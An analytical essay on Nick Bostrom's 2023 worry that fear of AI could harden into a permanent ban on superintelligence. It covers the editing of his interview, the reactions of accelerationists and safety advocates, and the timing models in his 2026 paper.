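# Nick Bostrom's worry that fear of AI could end in a permanent ban

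## What Bostrom said in the 2023 interview

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who has spent most of his career asking how humanity's future could go permanently wrong. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005 and ran it until it closed in April 2024. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he warned a wide readership that machines cleverer than people might be the last thing people ever make. In an interview published by the British online magazine UnHerd on 10 November 2023, he raised the opposite worry, that fear of AI might grow until nobody ever builds advanced AI, and humanity would then lose the best futures open to it. He thought this unlikely, and said in the same interview that people were still not worried enough about AI.

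The remark drew attention because Bostrom had written *Superintelligence*. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, recounts that the book began as one chapter of a survey of catastrophic risks and grew to take over the project. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who went on to lead OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the risk from AI. In a fable in the book, some sparrows look for an owl's egg so that a bigger bird can help them build their nests. One sparrow warns that the plan will ruin them unless they first try to master owl-taming. The others do not listen, and Bostrom leaves the story unfinished. The worried sparrow objects to the order of the steps and does not rule out having an owl eventually.

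### The terms, and the mood of 2023

Florence Read, the interviewer, asked early on what Bostrom meant by existential risk. In UnHerd's edited text of the conversation, he describes an outcome that ends the human story prematurely or permanently locks humanity into a state far worse than it could have had. Extinction is the obvious case. A worldwide surveillance dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would also count, if it were bad enough. The collapse of present civilisation might not, since another could rise from the ruins hundreds or thousands of years later.

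Superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Kathleen Miles reported in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* that Bostrom thinks its most likely form is a machine. The alignment problem is how to make sure that an AI system, however powerful, does what its builders intend. Which goals they should choose is a separate question. Bostrom told Read that the hard part of alignment is finding a way to steer the system that keeps working once it is smarter than the people steering it, when they may no longer understand what it is doing or why. They might have to get this right on the first try.

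Until 2023 these were specialist topics. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year. The same month the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, used an open letter to ask AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement listing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and two days later the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

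Bostrom found the speed of this change striking. He told Read that six to twelve months earlier, most of society had treated the subject as science fiction and top-level policymakers had ignored it entirely. He attributed the change mostly to the technology, because people had tried GPT-3, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, and had seen the improvement for themselves. This matters to his worry about a ban because he thought progress in AI had raised concern, and he expected more progress. He saw no clear barrier that would necessarily prevent systems arriving in one or two years from escaping human control, though he did not call that the most likely outcome.

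### The remarks in order

UnHerd published the video of the interview and an edited text. Jordan Chase-Young posted a longer transcript of the closing part on social media, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) quoted at length, with comments in between, in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*. The edited text and the transcript agree almost word for word where they overlap, so there is little reason to distrust the transcript, even though Chase-Young presented the remarks as a change of heart on Bostrom's part.

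Mowshowitz estimates that the first four-fifths of the conversation dealt with existential risk and only the last fifth, which includes this passage, with the possibility of too much caution. In the earlier part, Bostrom supported testing new models before release, to check that they would not help anyone make biological weapons or commit cybercrime, and solving alignment before superintelligence arrives. Someone who hears only the last fifth could easily mistake him for an opponent of precautions.

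When Read asked about the best case, Bostrom answered that the upsides were enormous and that it would be "tragic" if humanity never developed advanced AI, because all the paths to really great futures eventually lead through superintelligence, which he also called a kind of portal. He immediately added that the transition would carry major risks and that people needed to be extremely careful with it. His claim is about never developing advanced AI, so it is compatible with a long delay, and he named no date.

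Bostrom then said that over the past year or so he had started "slightly worrying" that the new attention to AI's risks and downsides might overshoot and end in a "permafrost", a situation in which AI is never developed. He still thought this unlikely, though less so than a year before, and gave no probability. UnHerd's editors cut an aside from this passage. In the transcript, Bostrom welcomes the new attention because people had neglected the subject for decades and could have used the time to prepare. Without the aside, he seems less supportive of those who had raised the alarm than he was.

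A fear that arose within a year could presumably fade as quickly, so the worry needs some explanation of why this one would last. Read offered the phrase "AI nihilism", and Bostrom took it up. He described a stigma so strong that nobody can say anything positive about AI, followed by what he called a lock-in effect, in which a state of affairs becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot undo it. Earlier in the interview he had described how a government might use AI to work out what every citizen thinks of its leader and tailor propaganda to each of them, until the regime was immune to overthrow. He returned to those tools here, saying that surveillance, propaganda and censorship could freeze whatever orthodoxy prevails in five or ten years, and that if it is hostile to AI, humanity never takes the next step.

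The idea that AI could preserve a consensus against AI is odd but consistent, provided the ban covers superintelligence and not the weaker systems that help enforce it. Bostrom doesn't make this distinction explicit, and he blurs it by speaking loosely of a ban "on AI". UnHerd's editors kept his point about stigma but cut the one about lock-in. This seems to me their most damaging cut, because the edited text gives no reason why the ban would be permanent.

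In the transcript, Bostrom then asks Read to plot how far the attitudes of the public and of policymakers had moved in the past year, and to suppose that they move as far in each of the next few years. The result would be something like a permanent ban, which he thought "could be very bad". UnHerd's editors removed the plotting and the supposition and printed only "There may pretty much be a permanent ban on AI." This turned a conditional claim into a statement that a ban was possible. The conditional claim is not strong evidence for or against a ban happening, since one unusual year is little basis for projecting a trend. Bostrom cannot have expected attitudes to keep moving at that rate, because he had just called a ban unlikely. He was pointing out how few more years like 2023 it would take to reach one.

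Bostrom wanted concern to rise a little further, to the optimal level, and then stop. This is consistent with his worry, because he thought the level of concern was slightly too low but its momentum was hard to check. Read called it a Goldilocks level of fear. In the transcript, Bostrom replied that he pictured concern as a "big wrecking ball" that nobody can control precisely. UnHerd's editors left the image out but kept the sentences after it, in which he says that people move in herds and that a stampede to say negative things about AI could destroy the future, so less is lost here than with the lock-in. Humanity might then, in his view, die out some other way, perhaps through synthetic biology, without ever having taken the risk of developing AI.

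Bostrom also imagined people concluding that they should wait a thousand years before developing advanced AI, and he doubted that civilisation would stay on track for that long. Such a delay would probably have the same effect as a permanent ban, even if nobody intended one.

When Read asked whether humanity was damned either way, Bostrom said he hoped it would be fine either way, but he would like AI to come before any radical revolution in biotechnology. A successful superintelligence could then deal with the dangers of the later technologies. He added that people also need time to prepare for AI. He thought it was more useful to ask which technologies to speed up or slow down at the margin than to ask whether a given technology is good or bad.

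### The question about regret

Between the remarks about a stampede and a thousand years, Read asked a question that is missing from UnHerd's edited text. She observed that programmes like hers invite scholars of existential risk to talk about terrifying futures, then asked, "Do you regret that focus on risk?"

In Mowshowitz's post, Bostrom's answer begins "Yeah, because I think, now", then turns to the past. He said there had been a deficit for decades: it should have been obvious that AI would eventually succeed and that people would then have to control it, yet perhaps 10,000 people were building AI while about five were thinking about control. Now that others recognise the problem, he said, there is "less need now maybe to add more to the sort of concern bucket". Read suggested that the doomerist work was done and Bostrom could move on. Bostrom again said "Yeah", but then took much of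 it back: some people still dismissed the risks, the optimal level of concern was slightly higher than the current level, and AI was more dangerous than most people had realised.

Bostrom's answer is better read as a change in where he thought extra effort was useful in late 2023 than as regret about his earlier work. Its first word, taken alone, does admit regret, and the "because" makes that word harder to dismiss as a verbal habit. But he opens most of his replies in this stretch of the conversation with "Yeah" or "Yes", including replies that go on to qualify what Read has just said. His reasons also don't give him cause to wish he had spent the earlier decades differently. If almost nobody was working on a hard and dangerous problem, he had reason to draw attention to it, and if many people now are, he has reason to do something else next.

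UnHerd's editors moved Bostrom's sentences about the optimal level of concern into the answer about herds, where they read as a plain statement of his position. The dispute over whether he had recanted therefore depends on words that the edited text omitted.

### "Tragic" and "existential catastrophe"

In these remarks, Bostrom calls a permanent ban "tragic", "very tragic" and "very bad", and talks about destroying the future. He does not call it an existential catastrophe, though that label follows from the definition he had given Read earlier if his view of superintelligence is right. A permanent ban would, by definition, last indefinitely. Whether it is bad enough to qualify depends on how far a world without superintelligence would fall short of what humanity could have reached. If, as he said, all the really great futures lie on the far side of superintelligence, the shortfall is enormous,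 even if nobody dies of the ban and life goes on much as before. Someone who thinks humanity could do very well without superintelligence can accept his definition and still reject the label.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post also concluded that a permanent regime against superintelligence, enforced with AI tools, would fit the concept even without a disaster.

Bostrom raised the worry again in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which lists a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban" among the ways a pause could go wrong. Such a ban can be called an existential catastrophe because of how much humanity would lose, even though Bostrom told Read in 2023 that it was "unlikely".

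## How accelerationists and safety advocates reacted

Jordan Chase-Young posted his transcript of the interview the day it came out, and his post started much of the argument over Bostrom's remarks. Accelerationists, who want companies to build advanced AI as fast as possible and think its dangers are overstated, mostly took the remarks as a recantation. Safety advocates, who believe advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe and call for precautions, mostly replied that they had thought the same for years. Most of the reactions below come from Mowshowitz's *Bostrom Goes Unheard*. Mowshowitz is a safety advocate and chose which reactions to quote, so they don't reliably show how common each view was.

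### The recantation reading

Chase-Young introduced the transcript with the word "FINALLY" and the claim that Bostrom "regrets focusing on AI risk". He added that Bostrom now worried that a fearful herd mentality would crush AI and destroy humanity's potential. The claim about herd mentality fits the transcript fairly well, though Bostrom had called this outcome unlikely. The claim about regret is based on the "Yeah" with which Bostrom began his answer to Read, and Chase-Young's summary omits Bostrom's view that there should still be more concern.

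Mowshowitz called the introduction "highly misleading" but would not call it a lie, and he thanked Chase-Young for supplying the text that let readers check it. He accepted that Bostrom had expressed regret, though he couldn't see what there was to regret. He also objected to the title of UnHerd's video, "How AI Will Lead to Tyranny", which he thought misled in the opposite direction.

Tyler Cowen, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, linked to Chase-Young's post with the words "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist". The joke refers to the investor Peter Thiel, who had repeatedly called Bostrom the Antichrist and who fears a world government that halts science in the name of safety. Even after the interview, Thiel still listed Bostrom among the "legionnaires of the Antichrist" in lectures that Reason (2025) reported on, beside Greta Thunberg and the AI safety writer Eliezer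 Yudkowsky. Thiel objects that they argue for world government, and Bostrom had not withdrawn his views on it. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Part II*, an interviewer reads Thiel a passage in which Bostrom asks for "effective global governance".

Peter Thiel's fears overlap with Bostrom's. In February 2024, Thiel told Tyler Cowen on the podcast Conversations with Tyler that a totalitarian world government scared him at least as much as the other existential risks. Bostrom's "permafrost", a permanent ban on AI kept in place by surveillance and censorship, could easily be a regime of that kind.

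Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, replied with "FFS", an abbreviated expletive that is too short to support much interpretation. Mowshowitz enjoyed the reply's honesty and thought it was the only accelerationist response he had seen that did not misdescribe Bostrom.

Louis Anslow wrote on social media that Bostrom had "broken ranks". In The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It*, he described Bostrom as a man who had reversed his position and feared he had started a stampede. Anslow also reported that Bostrom thought concern about AI was still slightly too low and a ban was unlikely. The headline, in which "doomers" admit to "going too far", gives no hint of either view.

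Anslow argues from history that half a century of opposition to nuclear power deprived the world of a great deal of carbon-free electricity, and that fossil fuels still replace the plants that close. He says exaggerated fears of biotechnology killed millions by worsening malnutrition in developing countries, and later fed unease about COVID vaccines. He considers the danger from superintelligent AI "purely theoretical and fictional", so he thinks Bostrom ignores history by ranking a ban as less likely than a hostile AI. He also distrusts arguments from extinction in general, because people will sacrifice almost anything to avoid it. His example is the wearable surveillance device that Bostrom floated in 2019 to prevent dangerous AI development.

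If Anslow is right about nuclear power and biotechnology, societies can do great harm by overreacting to a technology. That supports Bostrom's worry, although neither example ended in a permanent worldwide ban. It doesn't follow that the danger from AI is small. Nobody had built a superintelligence, so there would be no record of one doing harm even if the danger were large.

### The reply from safety advocates

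Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied that anyone who thought safety advocates wanted humanity never to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) had not been paying attention. AGI usually means a system that can do whatever a human mind can. Bensinger and Mowshowitz often use the term where Bostrom says "superintelligence".

Bensinger could support this by quoting his own statement from June 2022 that MIRI's leadership thought never building AGI "would be the worst catastrophe in history" and would lose nearly all of the future's value. He wrote this more than a year before the interview, so it cannot have been an attempt to limit the interview's damage. It is the best evidence against reading Bostrom's remarks as a recantation, because one of the most pessimistic organisations in the field had already taken a stronger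 position than the one accelerationists were welcoming as a defection.

Bensinger disagreed with Bostrom about the balance of risks. He agreed that overreaction was a real possibility but thought underreaction "hugely more likely, and hugely more costly". When people ask him for a realistic future in which humanity survives, he usually describes one where society is too cautious and takes far too long to build AGI, because real futures involve a lot of blundering. He considers that outcome moderately bad, but calls both rushing into superintelligence and never building it catastrophic.

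Bensinger claims that underreacting to AI would be far worse than overreacting. If a permanent ban would destroy nearly all of the future's value, underreaction could be far worse than a long delay, but not far worse than a permanent ban. Bensinger must therefore expect most overreactions to be temporary.

Mowshowitz went through Bostrom's remarks one at a time and found most of them familiar. He could think of nobody who explicitly denied that never building AGI would be tragic, or that AGI could help with the dangers of biotechnology and nanotechnology. He thought no clear thinker would have put the chance of a permanent ban at zero. His own guess was above 1%, and below 10% assuming that AGI is not especially difficult technically and that civilisation does not wreck itself for at least a few decades. These assumptions exclude worlds where AGI fails to arrive for reasons unrelated to fear.

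Mowshowitz says that if he had to choose between never building AGI and a very high chance that humanity soon dies out, he would choose never building it. He would accept some risk of extinction to avoid a permanent ban, and he puts his limit above 2% but far below 50%.

These limits imply a value for a world without AGI. Suppose that building AGI successfully is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. Someone who would accept at most a 10% risk of extinction to get AGI must value a world that never gets it at 90, because a 90% chance of 100 is worth 90. By the same arithmetic, Mowshowitz values a world without AGI at less than 98 but well above 50. MIRI's leadership, who thought a ban would lose nearly everything, would have to value that world at close to 0, and should then prefer building AGI, even at a 50% risk of extinction, to a permanent ban. They can avoid this conclusion by rejecting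 both options in favour of waiting until someone can build AGI safely. Still, people who agree that a ban would be "tragic" can disagree enormously about how much would be lost.

Bensinger and Bostrom were at odds partly because Bensinger described Bostrom as worried about a "strong chance" of overreaction, when Bostrom had called it unlikely. Mowshowitz suspected that the framing of the discussion had exaggerated Bostrom's change of mind. If so, the reading that Bostrom had recanted misled Bensinger even though he was arguing against it.

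### How hard AI is to stop, and how dangerous it is

Bostrom wanted slightly more public concern about AI, while Bensinger, as Mowshowitz reads him, wanted much more, and wanted it to be much more precise. According to Mowshowitz, they differ mainly over how much concern it takes to get proper precautions, which depends above all on how hard AI development is to stop. If governments can stop it easily, a little more concern is enough and a lot more could produce a ban. If they have to restrain rival companies and countries that have strong incentives to continue, even intense concern may achieve too little.

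Mowshowitz also complained of "whiplash" between two claims from critics of caution. One is that nobody can stop AI, so trying only makes things worse, and the other is that people could stop it so easily that they must not dwell on the risks. He says that some people switch between the two as convenient, but he doesn't name any who do. He places only Cowen on either side, reporting that Cowen essentially argued that nobody can prevent AGI for very long. Anslow and Thiel both treat technology as something that frightened people can halt, but Cowen's joke about the Antichrist does not commit him to that view.

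So the charge may fit accelerationists as a group but none of the individuals here. One person could also hold a version of both claims without contradiction, for instance that strict rules would cripple AI in America while China kept building it. But that person would have little reason to fear a permanent ban, which would have to bind China too.

The disagreement about the danger itself is more fundamental. If Anslow is right that the danger is fictional, even a short pause is a waste. According to Mowshowitz, Bensinger thinks AGI is very likely to end in disaster if it comes soon, in which case it is worth risking a few decades of needless caution. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson falls between them. Mowshowitz reports him as saying that the existential risks of waiting plausibly exceed those of going ahead.

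High estimates of the danger were still common among safety researchers three years later. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death at about 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives the same odds of a disastrous end if developers proceed as fast as they can. The top of Mowshowitz's 2023 range for the chance of a permanent ban is a fifth of that. The comparison is rough because the figures rest on different assumptions and come from different years. Still, anyone who accepts both would have to consider a ban far worse than extinction to worry more about overshoot.

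None of this commits safety advocates to a permanent ban. Christiano wants a pause that lasts until security and alignment are ready. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, which leaves later decades open. But the demands have hardened. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. A prohibition need not be permanent, but a campaign for one is closer to what Bostrom feared than the six-month halt that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023.

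### Whether too much caution can be corrected

A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where Mowshowitz published his post, thought too much caution was clearly better than too little. The commenter argued that an overly cautious humanity would have "a thousand years to correct that", while a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone and leave nobody to correct the mistake. The commenter added that society had changed so often in the past century that it was unlikely to go without AGI forever.

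The argument works well against a delay. Against a permanent ban, its first half assumes that people could later lift the ban, which is what Bostrom doubted. He had also said that civilisation was unlikely to stay on track for a thousand years. The argument therefore depends on the remark about social change, which has some force because most orthodoxies have not lasted. Bostrom would answer that past orthodoxies did not have AI-powered surveillance and propaganda to protect them. Mowshowitz sided with the commenter on this point. He was sceptical that social attitudes lock in for the very long term, and thought that Bostrom, as a philosopher, was used to thinking in permanent equilibria.

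In November 2026 the pseudonymous LessWrong author wolajacy offered a different reason why a pause might be hard to undo. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that rapid progress in AI depends on investment, which depends on momentum. A pause would frighten investors away, restarting would be difficult, and only Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, would still push AI forward. This plausibly explains how a short pause could become a long one, but it explains a permanent pause less convincingly, since better chips would keep making AI cheaper to build until somebody tried again.

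How safely humanity can wait also depends on the other dangers it faces in the meantime. Bostrom wanted AI to come before radical biotechnology. Mowshowitz expected it to be decades before synthetic biology or nanotechnology worried him more than nuclear war, unless AI sped them up. He thought that AI short of AGI was already making such dangers worse. One commenter pointed out that humanity could protect itself in other ways, such as by building colonies beyond Earth to guard against a pandemic, so only the extra safety that AI provides should count in its favour. Another wanted almost every other technological revolution to come before AI, as practice. People who think humanity can survive a long wait will consider a mistaken delay much less serious than Bostrom does.

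### Whether anyone can aim public concern

Rob Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, rejected the idea behind both Bostrom's wrecking ball and Read's Goldilocks level that concern is a single quantity that can be too high or too low. He expected society to underreact and overreact at once, "taking dramatic actions that don't help much" while neglecting simpler ones that would help more. If he is right, a country could overregulate useful applications of AI while leaving the most dangerous research unregulated. More concern would then not reliably reduce the risk, and a high level of concern would not mean that a ban was near.

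Mowshowitz made a similar point, arguing that the ideal level of concern depends on the quality of the response. A government that can restrict only the dangerous training runs needs less public alarm to act than one with only blunt tools, which also does more damage. He hoped for precise restrictions but doubted that they were available, and said people would have to use blunt ones if they had nothing else. He cited Bostrom's career as evidence that concern can be directed at particular risks to some extent. Without Bostrom's work, he argued, there would be much less concern about extinction from AI, but ordinary hostility to AI would have shrunk proportionally far less.

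## Why never building advanced AI could be a catastrophe

Bostrom had made most of his points about a permanent ban at least eight years before he repeated them to UnHerd. He had argued that humanity could ruin its future by halting technological progress, and had called the prospect of never developing advanced AI a "great tragedy". In 2023 he changed his mind about how likely people were to let that happen.

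### From 2002 to 2015

The definition of existential risk that Bostrom gave Read goes back to *Existential Risks* (2002), where permanence was already essential. He wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years would be extremely horrible, but he classed it as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover.

*Existential Risks* also covers disasters in which humanity survives. In one of them, a misguided world government or another static society stops technological progress. Bostrom imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and uses surveillance or mind control to make itself impossible to overthrow. If the movement were hostile to AI, the scenario would closely resemble the "permafrost" of 2023, including the lock-in.

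In *Existential risk prevention as global priority* (2013), Bostrom revised his classification and named one class of existential catastrophe permanent stagnation. Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature a civilisation could achieve. A permanent ban on superintelligence belongs in this class if no civilisation can get close to that limit without superintelligence. Bostrom also defends a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe of any kind. If a permanent ban is an existential catastrophe, this rule gives no reason to prefer it to extinction. That is hard to accept, since billions of people could live decent lives under a ban.

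In a 2015 interview with IBTimes UK, a year after *Superintelligence* came out, Bostrom said that the path to the best possible future goes through machine intelligence "at some point" and that it would be "a great tragedy if it were never developed". He also wanted researchers to work out how to control AI before anyone worked out how to build it. The article presents his hopes as surprising given his warnings. Accelerationists reacted similarly in 2023, when they welcomed the same view as a recantation, though he had already expressed it in 2015.

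Bostrom used to be more confident that superintelligence would come. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he wrote that if superintelligence is feasible, people will probably develop it sooner or later, so humanity will probably have to take the gamble "no matter what". Anyone who believes this has little reason to worry about a permanent ban. In 2023 he judged that a ban had become more likely, though his view of what people stood to lose had hardly changed.

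### Delay and permanence

A long delay and a permanent ban can look the same to the people living through them, but they differ enormously on the impersonal view, which counts all possible future people. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom started from the premise that advanced technology could support a vast number of happy lives across the reachable universe. Each year of delay is therefore a loss, because people who could have lived in that year never exist. He still concluded that utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its pace.

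His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. *An animated introduction to longtermism* reports his estimate that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth as much as speeding up technology by 10 million years. If humanity's future could last a billion years and every year is equally valuable, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of the total, which is also the expected loss from a one-point rise in the risk of losing everything.

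By the same arithmetic, waiting a thousand years for superintelligence loses a millionth of the future, so the wait is worthwhile if it reduces existential risk by more than 0.0001 percentage points. A permanent ban loses everything that only superintelligence could have provided, so on this view a ban is a catastrophe only if it never ends.

This assumes that humanity survives the wait. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, ten years of waiting carry about a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a thousand years about 63%. Bostrom doubts that civilisation would stay on track for that long. On the impersonal view, that risk is why a very long delay is so dangerous, and the lost time itself hardly matters.

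Bostrom cites a 2021 model by D. Binder that compares the danger of waiting with the danger of launching advanced AI. In the model, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the chance that something else destroys humanity that year. If that risk is 0.1% a year, even slow progress in safety justifies a long wait.

### The order in which technologies arrive

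In 2003, Bostrom argued for building superintelligence early because it could help protect humanity from other dangers. His example was advanced nanotechnology, which people might use in war or terrorism. Superintelligence could help humanity avoid that risk if it came first, but if nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both. Bostrom concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Twenty years later, he made the same point to Read using the example of biotechnology.

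Bostrom gave no figures, but invented ones can show how the argument works. Suppose biotechnology and nanotechnology each carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and AI carries 20%. If AI comes last, humanity's chance of getting through all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%, so the total risk is about 35%. If AI comes first, and would remove the other two risks if it went well, the total risk is 20%.

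Waiting would also give researchers time to make AI safer. With these figures, though, they would have to reduce its risk from 20% to about 1.2% for waiting to be as good as going ahead now. If the initial risk is 50%, as Irving and Christiano estimate, they would only have to reduce it to about 38%. So the argument is a strong reason to hurry only for people who already think AI is fairly safe.

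It also assumes that safe AI would remove the other risks completely and that nobody can reduce them without it. Both assumptions are doubtful. If ordinary precautions could halve the risks from biotechnology and nanotechnology, waiting would break even once the risk from AI fell from 20% to about 11%. The break-even point is also about 11% if precautions don't help and safe AI only halves the other risks.

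On the same figures, humanity would face a total risk of 19% if it never built superintelligence, all of it from biotechnology and nanotechnology. That is slightly less than the 20% risk from building AI first. In 2003 Bostrom assumed that people would build superintelligence eventually, so the only question was when. A permanent ban that held would make this assumption false. He could reply that dangerous inventions will keep coming, and that ten of them with a 10% risk each would carry a total risk of about 65%. Without a reply like this, the case against a permanent ban has to depend on how much better the future would be with superintelligence.

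### What people alive today stand to gain

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* estimates that benefit, but only for people who already exist. On this person-affecting view, people who never exist lose nothing, so extinction is bad only for those it kills. Bostrom was responding to calls for a pause or a permanent halt, including the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He argues that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else alive today will die within decades. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

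Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, which is what a permanent ban would mean. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, life expectancy with a launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as x is below about 97%.

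This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the threshold would drop to 33%, or 67% if it also made life twice as good. Medical progress without superintelligence would also lower the threshold, to 50% if people could expect to live 700 years anyway.

Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch, while safety research gradually reduces the risk. His model uses these quantities:

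- m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40 or 0.025.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.
- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r measures the speed of safety progress. If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so progress of 10% a year makes r about 0.105.
- t is the number of years until launch, by which time the risk has fallen to p₀e^(−rt).

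Expected remaining life has two parts, the years people live before the launch and the years they gain if they survive until then and it succeeds:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The launch date t* that makes this total as large as possible is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. With safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait is about 9.4 years if the initial risk is 50%, about 0.7 years if it is 20%, and zero if it is 5%.

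In both cases where waiting helps, it stops helping once the risk that the launch kills everyone has fallen to about 19%, and the model then allows the launch. Another year of research would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the gain and the loss cancel out. This is essentially Binder's rule, with a person's yearly chance of dying in place of humanity's. The waits are much shorter because people die far more often than civilisations.

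In this model, each year of progress lowers p₀ and shortens the remaining wait by exactly a year. People who repeated the calculation every year therefore wouldn't put off the launch forever, though one LessWrong commenter feared they would.

Under some assumptions, however, never launching is best for existing people. In the basic model this requires an extreme case, such as a 99% risk that research cannot reduce. Bostrom also tries a version where people discount the future by 3% a year, so the later centuries of a long life count for very little. In that version, never launching is best even at a 50% risk if there is no safety progress. So someone who cares only about people alive today can still favour a permanent ban if they are pessimistic enough about safety research.

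In more elaborate versions of the model, safety research moves faster once researchers have a finished system to study. The best strategy is then often to build the system quickly but pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The person-affecting view also changes which delays count as harmful. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, only about 8% of people alive today would survive a hundred-year pause, and for the rest it might as well be permanent. On the impersonal view, the same pause would do almost no harm as long as humanity survived it. The 2026 paper can therefore show that a very long pause would be terrible for existing people, but this doesn't make it an existential catastrophe. Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for future work that he said "might never get done".

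### Objections to the 2026 paper

Critics mostly objected to the moral view Bostrom had chosen to model. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, argued in the LessWrong discussion that ordinary people want things a count of life-years leaves out, including happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom had considered people's concern for their relatives, but only for relatives who are already alive. He thought this concern roughly cancelled out, because older people want their grandchildren to be safe while younger people want their grandparents to live long enough to benefit. The wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out this way, because hardly anyone wishes for the opposite.

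Another commenter reprogrammed the timing model to see how much a small concern for future generations would matter. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, launching after eight months gives existing people the longest life expectancy, 1,120 years. If they will give up a tenth of that to make the launch safer, they wait 11 years and can still expect to live 1,008 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 6%, a third of what it would have been at eight months. This seems to me the most useful of the objections, because it shows that the short waits depend on giving no weight to humanity's survival beyond the people now alive, a view very few people hold.

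The commenter habryka was much harsher, calling the person-affecting stance "deeply sociopathic" and comparing it to the attitude of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't care how many others he kills to avoid it. He added that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked everything for a very slim chance of immortality. In the simplest model, a chance slightly above 3% would have been enough. Another commenter said the stance isn't selfish and that committed altruists sincerely hold it. The comparison with a killer seems unfair, since Bostrom's models count the life of every existing person, but the point about earlier generations is harder to answer.

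Bostrom replied to Kulveit that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance was correct, or that it was the one he "would all-things-considered endorse". He thought it could be one part of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which different moral theories bargain over what to do. If ethics is complicated, he said, it makes sense to examine its parts separately. He told habryka that he had done the same for the impersonal view in his earlier papers. habryka did not object to the method, but complained that the paper often states its conclusions without making them conditional on that stance, for instance when it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy".

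Bostrom notes that the probability of doom in his models can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. One commenter objected that the simplest model, with its 97% threshold, would then justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this monstrous, yet a 97% chance of killing everyone is arguably worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to continue the species. Bostrom answered that he had never meant 97% as an acceptable risk, only as the point up to which a launch raises life expectancy in a model that ignores how fairly the extra years are shared. He also suggested that killing people by lottery might differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers were the same.

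In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accused Bostrom of setting himself up for a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from a view Bostrom doesn't necessarily hold. Bostrom does write that his analysis supports no particular policy on its own. But when Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper in this way, Bostrom agreed this was plausible and said he had no gift for staying "on message".

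Häggström also objected that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement would probably go too far, because it would amount to a blanket prohibition. But his rule would also ban superintelligence permanently if the majority never agreed.

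## Whether a pause could become permanent

Hardly any of the prominent people calling for restraint want humanity to forgo superintelligence forever, so a permanent ban would most likely begin as a temporary measure. Bostrom puts this possibility last in his 2026 list of fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. In this scenario, people accept a short moratorium so that society and safety research can catch up. It then becomes a permanent ban, or governments keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent.

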